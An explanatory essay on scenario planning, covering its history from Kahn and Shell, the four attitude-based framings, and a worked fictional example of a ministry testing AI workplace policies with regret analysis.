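# Optimistic, pragmatic, pessimistic and catastrophic scenarios: how they are built, and how they are used to think about technology and AI futures

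## What scenarios are and what the four framings mean

A scenario describes a course of events that leads from the present to one possible future. Armed forces, companies, governments and research groups write scenarios when a decision depends on events they cannot foresee. They usually write several, so that they prepare for more than the future they expect. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that answer the same question and are meant to be used together. One simple way to build a set is to answer the question four times, each time with a different attitude, or framing: optimistic, pragmatic, pessimistic and catastrophic.

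Every scenario in a set answers the same question, called the focal question, which needs a date and a place. EBSCO's *Scenario analysis*, a reference article, mentions a renter who wonders whether to plan on buying a house within the next six months. Suppose she lives in Leeds. Her focal question could be whether buying there by next spring would leave her better off in five years than continuing to rent. The driving forces are the factors whose course shapes the answer, which here are interest rates, local house prices and her job.

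A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. "House prices in Leeds have a 70 per cent chance of rising over the next five years" is a forecast. A scenario for a renter thinking of buying there would describe how interest rates fell in the second year, her employer opened another office nearby, and her street became expensive as a result. She learns from it what her purchase depends on, even if none of it happens.

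In practice people confuse scenarios with forecasts. In the discussions printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the work of an American commission on long-range futures, Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 planning report that put the population of the United States at 165 million in 1990. By 1965 the country already had 190 million people. The report's organiser had made the figure conditional on the low birth rates of the 1930s continuing, which made it close to a scenario. By Revelle's account, everybody took the number and ignored the condition, and so treated it as a forecast.

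Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that offered a real definition, and counted the words. "Future" appears in 53 of the 77. They combined the most common words into a composite definition: a scenario is a narrative about the future that is possible and plausible, concerns outside forces its users do not control, and belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. These definitions probably agree more than the field does, because the literature they searched came mainly from one school, intuitive logics, whose workshops build scenarios from the most important and most uncertain driving forces. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current State of Scenario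 Development*, reviewed the methods in use and found that people count almost all forecasting methods as scenario methods, and that most of these come with very little guidance on writing the story.

### From nuclear war to the business case

The practice began with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union in the 1950s to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some preferable to others. The word "scenario" came from Hollywood. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked that it emphasised making a story rather than a forecast.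 Defence analysts used the word in a narrow sense. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, told a RAND audience that it mostly meant the political and military events leading up to a crisis, which then served as the background for a war game. Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* continued its stories past the exchange of weapons. It assessed the casualties and, according to FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, described how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

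Kahn left to co-found the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961, and published *The Year 2000* with his colleague Anthony Wiener in 1967. They defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events constructed to draw attention to causes and decision points. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to *The Year 2000*, answers two complaints. The first was that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises. Kahn and Wiener replied that a planner's job requires dwelling on what can go wrong, though planners should also take an interest in what can go right. The second was that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. They replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and that anyone who finds a particular scenario unrealistic should criticise that scenario, not the method.

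The second reply seems only partly convincing. A story can mislead a general who knows it is not a prediction, by making one kind of crisis easy to picture. *Politically Unthinkable*, a later critique, makes the charge sharper by arguing that nuclear-use scenarios fail to engage with the historical record of wars and crises in which at least one side had nuclear weapons. If that is right, the whole genre shares this weakness, and judging scenarios one at a time, as Kahn and Wiener advise, would miss it.

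Two planners who approached Kahn, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, brought scenarios into business. Wilson's team wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market up to 1980, but Wack's oil scenarios became more famous. Millett points out that both men changed the meaning of the word. Kahn used "scenario" to mean the path to a future, while Wilson and Wack used it to mean the state of the world at the end, however it came about. The definition at the start of this section includes the path, because without it a reader has little basis for judging whether the ending could happen.

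The scenario method that spread most widely in business and finance is simpler than those of Kahn, Wilson or Wack. An analyst writes a base case, a best case and a worst case. According to EBSCO, the base case is roughly an average and follows what the analyst expects. In the best case every step goes better than expected, and in the worst case everything that could go wrong does. EBSCO also says that neither outer case should rest on unrealistic expectations, but this is hard to reconcile with requiring everything to go well or everything to go wrong. If a plan has six independent steps, each with an even chance of going better than expected, all six will do so about once in 64 tries. Defining the outer cases this way makes them unlikely, and they become less likely with each step the analyst adds.

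The same article tells the analyst to build one of the three scenarios from what he expects to happen, then closes by saying that no scenario is more likely than any other. These statements contradict each other. The contradiction reflects a real disagreement over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Kahn and Wack refused to use them, and Wilson used them at General Electric before giving them up.

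### Four instructions to a writer

The four framings seem to have no single inventor. They read most naturally as the three business cases plus a fourth for the losses that a "realistic" worst case leaves out. Each framing is an instruction to the writer, and the example of the renter's house shows how a writer might follow it.

| Framing | Instruction to the writer | The renter's story |
|---|---|---|
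| Optimistic | Let the main uncertainties resolve well. | Rates fall, she keeps her job and the house gains value. After five years she is far ahead of where renting would have left her. |
| Pragmatic | Let people and institutions cope about as well as they usually do. | Rates rise and the boiler fails. She changes jobs once, asks the bank for a longer loan and gets it. She ends slightly ahead. |
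| Pessimistic | Let the uncertainties resolve badly, but leave recovery possible. | She loses her job in the second year, sells at a loss and goes back to renting. Her savings take several years to return. |
| Catastrophic | Make the loss vast or irreversible. | The ground under the house gives way and her insurance does not cover it. She still owes the whole loan, and she is too near retirement to earn it back. |

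An instruction to write an optimistic or pessimistic scenario governs what happens in the story, though it is easily mistaken for an instruction about tone. At one of the sessions recorded in *Toward the Year 2000*, the sociologist Daniel Bell retold a tale about a sultan who asks a soothsayer for his future. The soothsayer says that all the sultan's relatives will die before him, and the sultan has him killed. A second soothsayer makes the same prediction by saying that the sultan will outlive all his relatives, and is rewarded. If an optimistic scenario differs from a pessimistic one only in wording, as these predictions do, it adds nothing to the set, since a plan that survives one will survive the other. At the same session, Martin Shubik also drew from the tale the lesson that the uglier wording can be the more sophisticated one. His example was asking hospital administrators how many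 people they wanted to kill that year, when they would expect to be asked how many lives they would save.

The four words don't mark points on a single line from good to bad. They differ in this from demographers' high, middle and low projections, which all give values for the same quantity, the number of people, under different assumptions. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe how desirable an outcome is, which is an old way of sorting futures. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes a goal-oriented approach, which starts from a future that is "either desirable to achieve or avoid" and then considers what events might lead there.

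A pragmatic scenario is realistic, particularly about how people behave under strain. It can fall anywhere between good and bad. If a country's ministries usually handle floods badly, the pragmatic scenario for its next flood is grim. A pragmatic scenario is also not quite the same as the future people expect, because it can contain a large surprise, provided that people respond with their usual mixture of competence and delay. By contrast, the "surprise-free" projection that Kahn and Wiener built in their paper for the same volume extends present tendencies and current expectations, so it seems less surprising than any other specific possibility.

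Kahn and Wiener also warned in the paper that scientists, engineers and managers with an interest in policy often overrate the social effects of technology and become extremely optimistic or pessimistic, while people who look more to the cultural heritage rely too heavily on continuity and inertia. A writer who chooses the pragmatic framing to avoid the first error risks making the second.

"Catastrophic" describes the size of a loss and whether anyone can undo it. The closest precedent for this framing is again Kahn's work. On the lecture tours that became *On Thermonuclear War*, he showed graphs of casualties under various wartime conditions. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reproduces one of the captions from a history of RAND, "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states". Readers of the book found Kahn's views clear-headed or repulsive, depending on their politics.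 Still, it is hard to dismiss the caption's claim that two terrible outcomes can differ enormously in how many people survive. A planner who labels both "worst case" loses that distinction.

One scenario can fit two of these labels because they describe different things. If a government handles an epidemic about as well as governments usually do, but this falls far short of what is needed to control the disease, the scenario is both pragmatic and catastrophic. A future can also be good for one group and catastrophic for another, as in the soothsayers' prediction that the sultan will live a long life and his relatives will die early.

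Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred likely innovations provides a less fanciful example. They expected most readers to accept the first twenty-five as progress, including a great expansion of tropical farming and forestry. But they noted that this expansion could shift economic and military power between parts of the world and disrupt competing industries. A tropical grower would call that future optimistic, while people in a town that lived from a competing crop and never found another living could fairly call it catastrophic. The focal question therefore needs to specify whose gains and losses count, along with the date and place. Otherwise, two people can correctly give the same scenario different labels.

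### Possible, plausible, probable

A future is possible if logic, physical law and known facts do not rule it out. It is plausible if people judge that it could happen in a way that fits what they know. It is probable if it has a substantial numerical chance.

A thousandfold rise in Leeds house prices within a year is possible, since it would break no law of nature, but it isn't plausible, because the renter would struggle to tell a believable story of how it happened. A lottery win that pays off her loan is plausible, since everyone knows how lotteries work, but very improbable. Hudson Institute's text treats plausibility as a great virtue in a scenario, but advises looking beyond the most plausible or conventional cases because history regularly includes events that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

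### What people use a set for

The most direct use of scenarios is to test a plan. The renter can take one plan, say a smaller house with a fixed rate and half a year's wages in the bank, and ask how it fares in each of her four stories. A list of separate risks is enough for some preparations, such as buying insurance against accidents or carrying an umbrella, but it misses how one risk can lead to another. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2014) gives an example in which rain causes an accident, the accident jams the traffic, the roads flood, and the emergency crews can't get through. Writing a scenario means working through that chain of events. Kahn and Wiener similarly claimed that a story forces analysts to deal with details and dynamics they could avoid if they kept to abstractions.

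A set of scenarios can also help people notice change early. Someone who has imagined the path to a bad outcome has some idea of its first steps and can pick out signposts, which are observable events that would show the world moving towards one scenario and away from another. For the renter, a signpost might be a hiring freeze at her firm. Finally, scenarios help people communicate, because specialists can share stories with each other and with decision-makers more easily than they can share tables. According to the Hudson Institute's text, scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on but may do little or nothing for the others.

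That concession leads to the first of three disputes about such sets of scenarios, which is whether labels such as "best case" and "catastrophic" help people judge the future or distort their judgement by fixing their attention and mood in advance. The second is about how many scenarios to use. EBSCO warns that too few skew the outlook and too many make it hard to reach a decision, which is sensible but doesn't settle the right number. The third is about how a plausible future differs from a merely possible one, and who gets to decide.

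## The case for building scenarios from attitudes

People who build scenarios from attitudes defend the method mainly on the grounds that it is easy to use. Many other methods begin by asking a group what it is uncertain about, which is hard to answer for people who have never done planning work. An attitude such as optimism gives them somewhere to start. A nurse, a union official and a banker may disagree about which forces will shape the labour market, but each can say what it would look like if things went well.

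The nearest known ancestor of the four framings has the same advantage. The Stanford Research Institute developed one of the first explicit scenario techniques after Kahn's, a matrix whose columns are scenarios fixed in advance. According to *The Current State of Scenario Development*, there are usually four: the future people expect, a best case, a worst case and one that differs sharply from the other three. The rows list parts of the world, such as population, environment and technology. Participants fill in the cells, so that each column describes a whole future and each row shows how one subject varies between futures. They "do not have to struggle with the uncertainties of the future", because the organisers have already chosen the futures and ask only what each would mean. The match with the four framings is loose, since the fourth column could describe a pleasant future.

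The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars described the general procedure in 1987. The scenario writer chooses an optimistic or pessimistic theme and gives each variable a value to match. Scenarios made this way tend to be consistent, but the theme limits how many outcomes the writer considers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a group with one afternoon and no consultant.

Building scenarios from attitudes also makes a group write down futures it would rather avoid. Someone who keeps bringing up ruin in an ordinary planning meeting looks disloyal, but if the chair has assigned her the pessimistic scenario, she is doing her job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* opens with Billy Mitchell, the American general who proposed that aircraft could sink battleships by bombing them. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, called the idea "so damned nonsensical and impossible" that he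 would stand on the bridge while Mitchell tried. An instruction to write the pessimistic future of the battleship would have obliged somebody in Baker's department to work out how a bomb might hit one. The example is selective, though, because officials also dismiss plenty of ideas that really are nonsense, and articles don't open with those cases.

### A hopeful, a dark and a mixed future of work

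Organisations use sets of this kind. A presentation by Ireland's Health Research Board lists three scenarios of the European Union in 2040 that the EU's drugs agency used: "EU harmony", "Barely managing" and "House of cards". The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, produced a much fuller example, *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), which gives a mixed, a dark and a hopeful account of work in 2050. It described the mixed account as a business-as-usual projection in which people's decisions show "both intelligence and stupidity", which is close to the pragmatic framing.

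Participants in about thirty national workshops discussed what their countries should do about the problems in the scenarios. They worked in groups for government, business and labour, education, the arts, and science. The Millennium Project distilled their hundreds of suggestions into 93 actions and asked international panels of experts how feasible and effective each would be. People from many fields can evidently work with such a set of scenarios. The exercise had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether a different set would have led them to better actions.

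One good feature of the three scenarios is that they all divide a world workforce of 6 billion people into the same groups.

| World workforce in 2050 | Mixed | Dark | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Self-employed | 2 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| In the informal economy | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion |

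The common measures show things that are not clear from the scenarios' titles. The hopeful future has no more employees than the dark one. It is hopeful because 3 billion people work for themselves, many with a basic income behind them, and a reader who values a steady employer might not call that an improvement on the mixed future. In the last row, the mixed scenario calls its final billion people "unemployed or in transition", while the hopeful one describes the same number as "in transition to self-employment". Basic income plays a larger part in supporting them in the hopeful scenario, but some of the improvement is in the wording.

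The set also shows why someone might want a fourth, catastrophic framing. In the dark scenario, a lone attacker uses synthetic biology to kill more than 125 million people in 2035. The story then moves on to dirty bombs and riots, and the workforce in 2050 is still 6 billion. Even the mixed scenario includes at least 25 million deaths from bioterrorism over twenty years. These catastrophes are episodes in stories about something else, and no scenario was written to work out how such losses would affect work worldwide. Business scenario sets more often omit extreme losses altogether. EBSCO's advice that a worst case should avoid unrealistically low expectations gives analysts a respectable reason to leave them out, which a separate catastrophic framing removes.

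An old objection to sets like these is that they encourage managers to settle on the middle. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article about Pierre Wack, managers given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario are tempted to split the difference, and those given three along a single dimension are tempted to pick the middle one as the most likely. A defender of the four framings can reply that the pragmatic scenario isn't meant as a midpoint, though most managers would probably read it as one unless told otherwise.

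### The procedure, with an invented example

Suppose the labour ministry of a country with 20 million people has to decide how quickly to allow AI in the country's workplaces. The country and all its numbers are fictitious.

The ministry first sets the focal question, which is how AI will have changed paid work by 2050 for people who live in the country. This wording excludes the shareholders of foreign software firms, whose gains could otherwise make a bad future look good. The ministry then chooses three measures: the share of adults aged 20 to 64 in paid work, the pay of the middle earner after inflation, and the number of adults of that age living in the country. The third is needed because the share in paid work would rise if unemployed people emigrated, even if no one had found a job. The ministry chooses the measures before writing the stories because a writer who chooses them afterwards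 can pick ones that suit the scenario's optimism or pessimism.

Next, everyone agrees on the present facts before receiving a framing. The country has 12 million adults aged 20 to 64, of whom 9 million (75 per cent) have paid work. About a million of these workers answer customers or process paperwork. EBSCO recommends separating the assumptions the analyst feels confident about from the rest. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2050 is already alive, so the ministry can be confident that the population will age, and it expects ageing to reduce the 12 million to about 11 million. It is much less sure about the price of AI, how reliably it will work and how many firms will sell it. The four scenarios may differ on these uncertain points but must share the other assumptions and the present facts.

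A different small team then writes each framing, and no team reads another's draft until all four are finished. When one person writes the whole set, the pessimistic story easily becomes the optimistic one with every outcome reversed. But a future can be bad for reasons unrelated to what made the good one good. Plentiful jobs might make one future pleasant, while a broken payment system ruins another that also had plentiful jobs. The teams also write to the same length, so that no future seems more convincing just because it has more detail. The Millennium Project kept each of its scenarios to about ten pages.

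All four teams assume that today's law stays in force. This matters because the ministry wants to test new laws against the stories later, which works only if the stories concern forces it doesn't control. The Millennium Project's dark scenario would be awkward to use this way. Much of its misery follows from governments having no long-term strategy, so a world body would have to rewrite the story before testing such a strategy against it. A single country has less of a problem, since it can treat other governments' failures as outside forces.

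When the drafts come in, the ministry sends back any turn of events that has no cause. A writer who says that wages rose also has to say who paid more and why they had to. The Millennium Project's hopeful scenario does this well when it explains how countries paid for a basic income. On average, 20 per cent of the new money came from reducing tax havens, 12 per cent from value-added tax, 11 per cent from licensing and taxing robots, and the rest from other listed sources. A reader who thinks that governments will never close the tax havens can see that a fifth of the money would be missing.

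Asking for causes can also narrow people's range of estimates, though. Paul Schoemaker's article in MIT Sloan Management Review cites his own work, in which this sometimes happened when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes and found the reasons not credible.

The ministry also checks that each story is internally consistent and fits the agreed facts. An early optimistic draft has hospitals, schools and care homes taking on 3 million extra people. Even if a million of them come from closed offices, the country would need 11 million workers. That is every working-age adult it expects to have in 2050, including students and the seriously ill, so the team cuts the number. An early pessimistic draft has firms replacing their staff because software is cheap, and going bankrupt because software is expensive. Both can happen only if the price rises in between, so the team has to add that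 rise and explain it.

### Four futures of paid work

In the optimistic scenario, a dozen firms sell AI systems that do office work reliably by 2032. Customers can switch between them, so prices stay low. The million people who work in paperwork and customer service lose those jobs over fifteen years, but the population is ageing, and hospitals and builders are so short of staff that they raise wages to attract them. The new machines make the hospitals and builders productive enough to afford the higher wages. In 2036 a bank discovers that its lending software has been rejecting creditworthy small firms for three years. By then several towns have lost their main employer, and two never recover.

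In the pragmatic scenario, software works well in some trades and badly in others, and firms take years to find out which. Call centres close faster than the ministry expected. Its retraining courses open two years late, and by then employers want different skills. About half of the displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, and most of the rest take worse ones. The unions win longer notice periods, but employers evade some of them.

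In the pessimistic scenario, software is cheap until 2034. By then firms have dismissed the people who could do the work without it, and two suppliers have bought up their rivals. The two suppliers triple their prices, and the profits leave the country. Offices stop hiring school-leavers, and foreign companies that used to buy clerical services from the country automate them at home. Tax revenue falls while more people claim benefits, so the government cuts pensions. Hospitals still benefit from the same software, which finds cancers earlier than doctors did. By the late 2040s new suppliers are undercutting the two large ones, and a few employers have cautiously begun to hire again.

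In the catastrophic scenario, a single supplier's software runs all the region's power grids, payment systems and hospital pharmacies by 2040. One night in January 2043, a faulty update reaches all of them. The last crews who could run the grid by hand retired years ago, and attempts to restart it wreck transformers that take years to replace. The payment records and their backups are lost. Hundreds of thousands of people die that winter, and nearly half of the working-age adults die or emigrate within a few years. One port has power throughout because the harbour board never replaced its old manual switchgear.

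| Measure | Today | Optimistic, 2050 | Pragmatic, 2050 | Pessimistic, 2050 | Catastrophic, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 20 to 64 in paid work | 75% | 80% | 72% | 58% | 35% |
| Pay of the middle earner (today = 100) | 100 | 150 | 120 | 85 | 40 |
| Adults aged 20 to 64 in the country | 12 million | 11 million | 11 million | 10 million | 6 million |

The ministry then names signposts. It can find good ones by looking for a step that a particular story can't do without. "More firms use AI" would be useless because it happens in all four stories. *The Current State of Scenario Development* describes how IBM uses a similar technique for research investments. Scientists work backwards from each scenario to the breakthroughs it requires, and the client watches for those breakthroughs and acts if they come. By the same reasoning, the ministry's signpost for the pessimistic story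 is that two suppliers hold most of the market and raise prices when contracts come up for renewal. For the catastrophic story, it could watch for the closure of the last control room with a crew trained to work by hand, or for one company's software running both the grid and the banks.

### Testing three policies

The ministry is considering three policies. Fast adoption would waive most approvals and subsidise firms that automate. Adoption with oversight would allow the same software, but inspectors would check it in power, payments and hospitals, and operators would have to keep people trained to take over. Restriction would bar AI from a long list of occupations and from essential services.

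A panel imagines each policy in force in each story and gives it a score from 0 to 100, judging the three measures together. Fast adoption scores very high if the software is good and very low if one supplier's mistake can stop the country. Restriction gives up most of the gains in the optimistic story. In the catastrophic story, it keeps the country running but scores only 40, because the neighbouring countries that buy its exports have collapsed.

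A robust option does acceptably in every scenario. According to *Grasping the Future*, a planner can carry out such decisions with confidence. If a decision works in only one or two futures, the planner should hedge, or go ahead while watching for early warning signals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) likewise gives testing the robustness of strategies as a reason to have several scenarios.

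However, the ministry has to define "acceptably". If it accepts any score of 30 or more, fast adoption fails and the other two policies pass, since neither ever scores below 30. If it requires at least 35, all three fail.

Regret can distinguish between the two policies that passed. A policy's regret in a scenario is the best score any policy gets in that scenario minus the policy's own score. In the optimistic scenario the best score is 90, so restriction, which scores 30, has a regret of 60. The table gives each score with its regret in brackets.

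| Policy | Optimistic | Pragmatic | Pessimistic | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 90 (0) | 60 (0) | 20 (30) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Adoption with oversight | 75 (15) | 60 (0) | 45 (5) | 30 (10) | 15 |
| Restriction | 30 (60) | 40 (20) | 50 (0) | 40 (0) | 60 |

A cautious ministry chooses adoption with oversight, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That policy ties for first in the pragmatic scenario and comes first in none of the other three, but it is never far behind the best policy.

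Now suppose an official wants to raise restriction's catastrophic score from 40 to 95. She argues that if restriction keeps the faulty software out of the country, the factories there will be the only ones in the region still working, and the whole region will buy from them. The new score is extravagant, higher than any in the optimistic scenario, but the panel gives in. This raises the regret in the catastrophic scenario to 95 for fast adoption and 65 for oversight, and these are their largest regrets. Restriction's largest regret is still 60, from the optimistic scenario. That is the lowest of the three, so the ministry should choose restriction.

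Changing one cell out of twelve has reversed the decision, even though the three more ordinary futures are the same as before. Without the catastrophic column, oversight comes out best with a largest regret of 15, whichever number the official prefers. The decision switches when the score in the changed cell reaches 90. Below that, oversight's catastrophic regret stays under 60 and it remains the best choice, so the panel could have accepted a rise from 40 to 85 without changing the decision. Knowing this threshold, the panel can discuss whether restriction would really protect the country well enough to score 90, instead of quarrelling vaguely about doom.

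If the loss is vast and permanent, perhaps the catastrophic scenario ought to decide the matter. But regret uses no probabilities, so it gives a disaster that hardly anyone expects the same treatment as the muddle that most people expect. The result also depends on the scale. A floor of zero implies that nothing can be much worse than a bad labour market. If the panel could give negative scores, and gave both fast adoption and oversight less than −20 in the catastrophe, restriction would win even with its original score of 40.

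Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. We can see this by adding a fourth policy to the original scores, running every workplace on paper, which scores 0 in the first three scenarios and 95 in the catastrophe. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 90. But it raises the best catastrophic score to 95, which gives oversight a regret of 65 and makes restriction the recommended policy, with a largest regret of 60. A ministry should be suspicious of a recommendation that changes when someone adds an option nobody wants. Choosing the policy with the highest worst score is simpler and avoids this problem, but it can't separate oversight from restriction, because both have a worst score of 30. Raising restriction's catastrophic score to 95 doesn't break the tie.

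### When every event shares one mood

The procedure is most likely to go wrong at the writing stage. A writer who starts from a mood may choose events because they suit it. In her optimistic future, the software is reliable, wages rise, the neighbours are peaceful and the climate turns out better than feared, while in her pessimistic one all of these go badly. Each event may be believable by itself, but only the mood she was told to write in connects them.

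Sometimes bad events do arrive together for a reason. In the Millennium Project's mixed scenario, recessions reduce tax revenue, so countries that have promised a basic income have to cut the payments, and people migrate to places where the payments are safer. The ministry's pessimistic story similarly links falling wages to smaller pensions. A rule against several misfortunes in one story would exclude these connections, which are much of what readers can learn from a scenario. The events to question are those that would still be in the story if the others had gone differently, and that the writer can explain only by pointing to the scenario's label.

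The usual remedy is to put a setback in the good scenario and a success in the bad one. The Millennium Project does this throughout. In its hopeful future, the US Congress fails to pass a guaranteed income in 2025 and passes one only in the early 2030s, after the cost of living has begun to fall. In its dark future, new technologies lengthen lives and give remote villages online access to education and medicine, but the same access gives more people the means to do harm.

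It also puts the same institution in two scenarios. In both, governments create an online body, the International S&T Organization, to monitor new technology. It works tolerably well in the mixed future, but in the dark one it becomes a site of information warfare that nobody can trust. Comparing the two shows that setting up such a body isn't enough, and that much depends on keeping its information trustworthy.

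The optimistic team could follow the rule by adding a rainy summer, but it would learn nothing from that setback. The bank's faulty lending software is a better choice because it comes from the same reliance on AI that makes the rest of the story pleasant, and it leaves two towns without a future. The port's old switchgear in the catastrophic scenario is more useful still. It is the one success in a ruined country, and it suggests a step the ministry could take now under any of the three policies, which is to keep some equipment that people can work by hand.

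Schoemaker goes further than adding exceptions and builds the attitudes into his ten-step method. The planner puts all the good outcomes into one scenario and all the bad ones into another, looks for places where these contradict known trends or themselves, discards the combinations that can't hold, and builds new scenarios from the rest. On this view, the attitudes are a good way to begin, but it is a mistake to stop with the first two scenarios.

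His extra step would reveal a gap left by scenarios built from setbacks and successes. The ministry's optimistic scenario has excellent software and plenty of work, and its pessimistic one has expensive software and little work. Neither team had any reason to write about a country where the software is cheap, never fails and does nearly everything, so hardly anyone can find a job. That future fits neither mood, but it may be the one that most worries the people who work there.

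## The case for building scenarios from driving forces or fixed archetypes

The ministry's teams missed a future with cheap, reliable software and hardly any jobs because it fit none of their moods. Two established methods could have led them to it, because both start from how the world changes and judge later whether the result is good. In intuitive logics, a group identifies the driving forces that matter most to its question and combines them. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, instead starts from four general patterns of change, or archetypes, and asks what each would do to the subject.

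### From one question to four corners

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, divide intuitive logics into eight stages:

1. The group settles the focal issue, such as how AI will have changed paid work by 2050.
2. It lists the driving forces that bear on the issue.
3. It joins related forces into clusters and draws arrows from cause to effect. Each cluster ends in one "resolved outcome", such as the price that firms pay for software. The drawing does not yet show whether the price goes up or down.
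4. It prepares two versions of each cluster, one for each of the two most extreme outcomes that it still finds plausible.
5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they affect the focal issue, and keeps the top two.
6. It crosses those two in a two-by-two matrix, so that each corner combines one outcome from each cluster.
7. It notes the main features of each corner.
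8. It writes a story for each corner, explaining how those outcomes came about.

Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate the clusters with coronavirus deaths in the United Kingdom. One version of the cluster traces the causes of a low number of deaths, and the other the causes of a high number. The word "plausible" in stage 4 is meant to free people from thinking about probabilities, but in an experiment by the same researchers, people took "plausible" and "probable" to mean much the same thing.

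Suppose the ministry keeps two clusters, one about the share of today's paid work that software can do by 2050 and the other about how many firms sell that software.

| | Many firms sell the software | Two firms sell the software |
|---|---|---|
| **It can do a fifth of today's paid work** | Prices stay low. Most people keep a job, and pay rises slowly. | Employers depend on costly software and cut wages to pay for it. |
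| **It can do nearly all of today's paid work** | Goods are cheap, but hardly anyone can find a job. | Hardly anyone can find a job, and most of the savings go to two foreign firms. |

The missing future is in the lower left corner, and finding it didn't depend on anyone's optimism or pessimism. The matrix also shows what separates it from its neighbours. The lower right corner is worse because of the number of suppliers, which the ministry can watch and perhaps influence.

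### Shell before the oil shock

Crawford notes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* that people sometimes call intuitive logics the "Shell approach". Much of its reputation comes from the scenarios that Shell's planners wrote before the 1973 oil crisis. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) is an insider's account, written twelve years after the crisis.

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and unintentionally assumed that existing trends would continue. Later studies of the year 2000 suggested that the company could not go on expanding and that the oil market would shift in favour of sellers. Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. Wack, who worked for the French company and knew Herman Kahn's scenarios, tried the technique there. He built a two-by-two matrix from the availability of natural gas and whether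 France would liberalise its oil market. He found it little help, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

Four scenarios for the whole company fared no better in 1971. One continued the existing plan. In another, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take in 1975, when their agreement with the oil companies was due for renegotiation. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, demand shifted towards coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers could not see how to use them.

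Wack's team then studied the governments and companies whose decisions would shape the market. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within years, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but it could not usefully spend the income from the 20 million barrels a day that the oil companies would want from it by 1985, so it would do better to leave some in the ground. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and a use for all the money. The United States, Western Europe and Japan were about to need much more imported oil, and a shortage would follow if each exporter pursued its own interest.

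He called such developments predetermined, meaning that their causes had already happened and their consequences were still to come. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people know that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later. The ministry's ageing population is predetermined in the same sense.

In September 1972 the team showed top managers six scenarios in two families, A and B. The three A scenarios assumed an oil supply disruption in 1975 and differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody solved the problem. The B scenarios assumed there would somehow be enough oil. They were meant to make managers doubt that assumption, which most of them held.

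The most instructive scenario in the B family depended on three very unlikely developments. First, explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's own staff gave each province a 30 per cent chance, so even with only three provinces and independent odds, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 per cent. Second, the exporters had to drain their reserves to suit their customers. Third, because no spare capacity would remain, the period had to pass without a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand.

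The presentation impressed top managers and seemed to please the level below them, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. For the 1973 scenarios, the planners dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain, though they did not know when it would come or how high prices would go. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that failed to arrive, much as the ministry measured the regret of each policy. The planners warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners that refining would become a low-growth industry. The embargo began in October and, Wack admits, convinced any managers who still had doubts.

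Later accounts make the achievement sound larger and neater than Wack's article does. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that a scenario anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Wack's article does mention a tripling, but of the producing governments' tax take in 1975, and it belongs to the set of scenarios that managers found useless. Mechanical Dolphin's *This is Wack*, a blog post, quotes *The Economist* as crediting Wack with anticipating two oil shocks, but his article covers only the first. The website Futures Garden repeats a story that Shell rose from seventh to second among the oil majors, and adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. Oil companies rise for many reasons, and we can't know how Shell would have done in the 1970s without scenarios.

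Shell's scenarios were not all Wack's work. According to a history that Salzburg Global distributed, Shell's executives received their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, around the time the company brought in Wack to win their attention. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits his colleague Ted Newland equally and says, more cautiously, that the planners had "to some extent envisioned" the crises.

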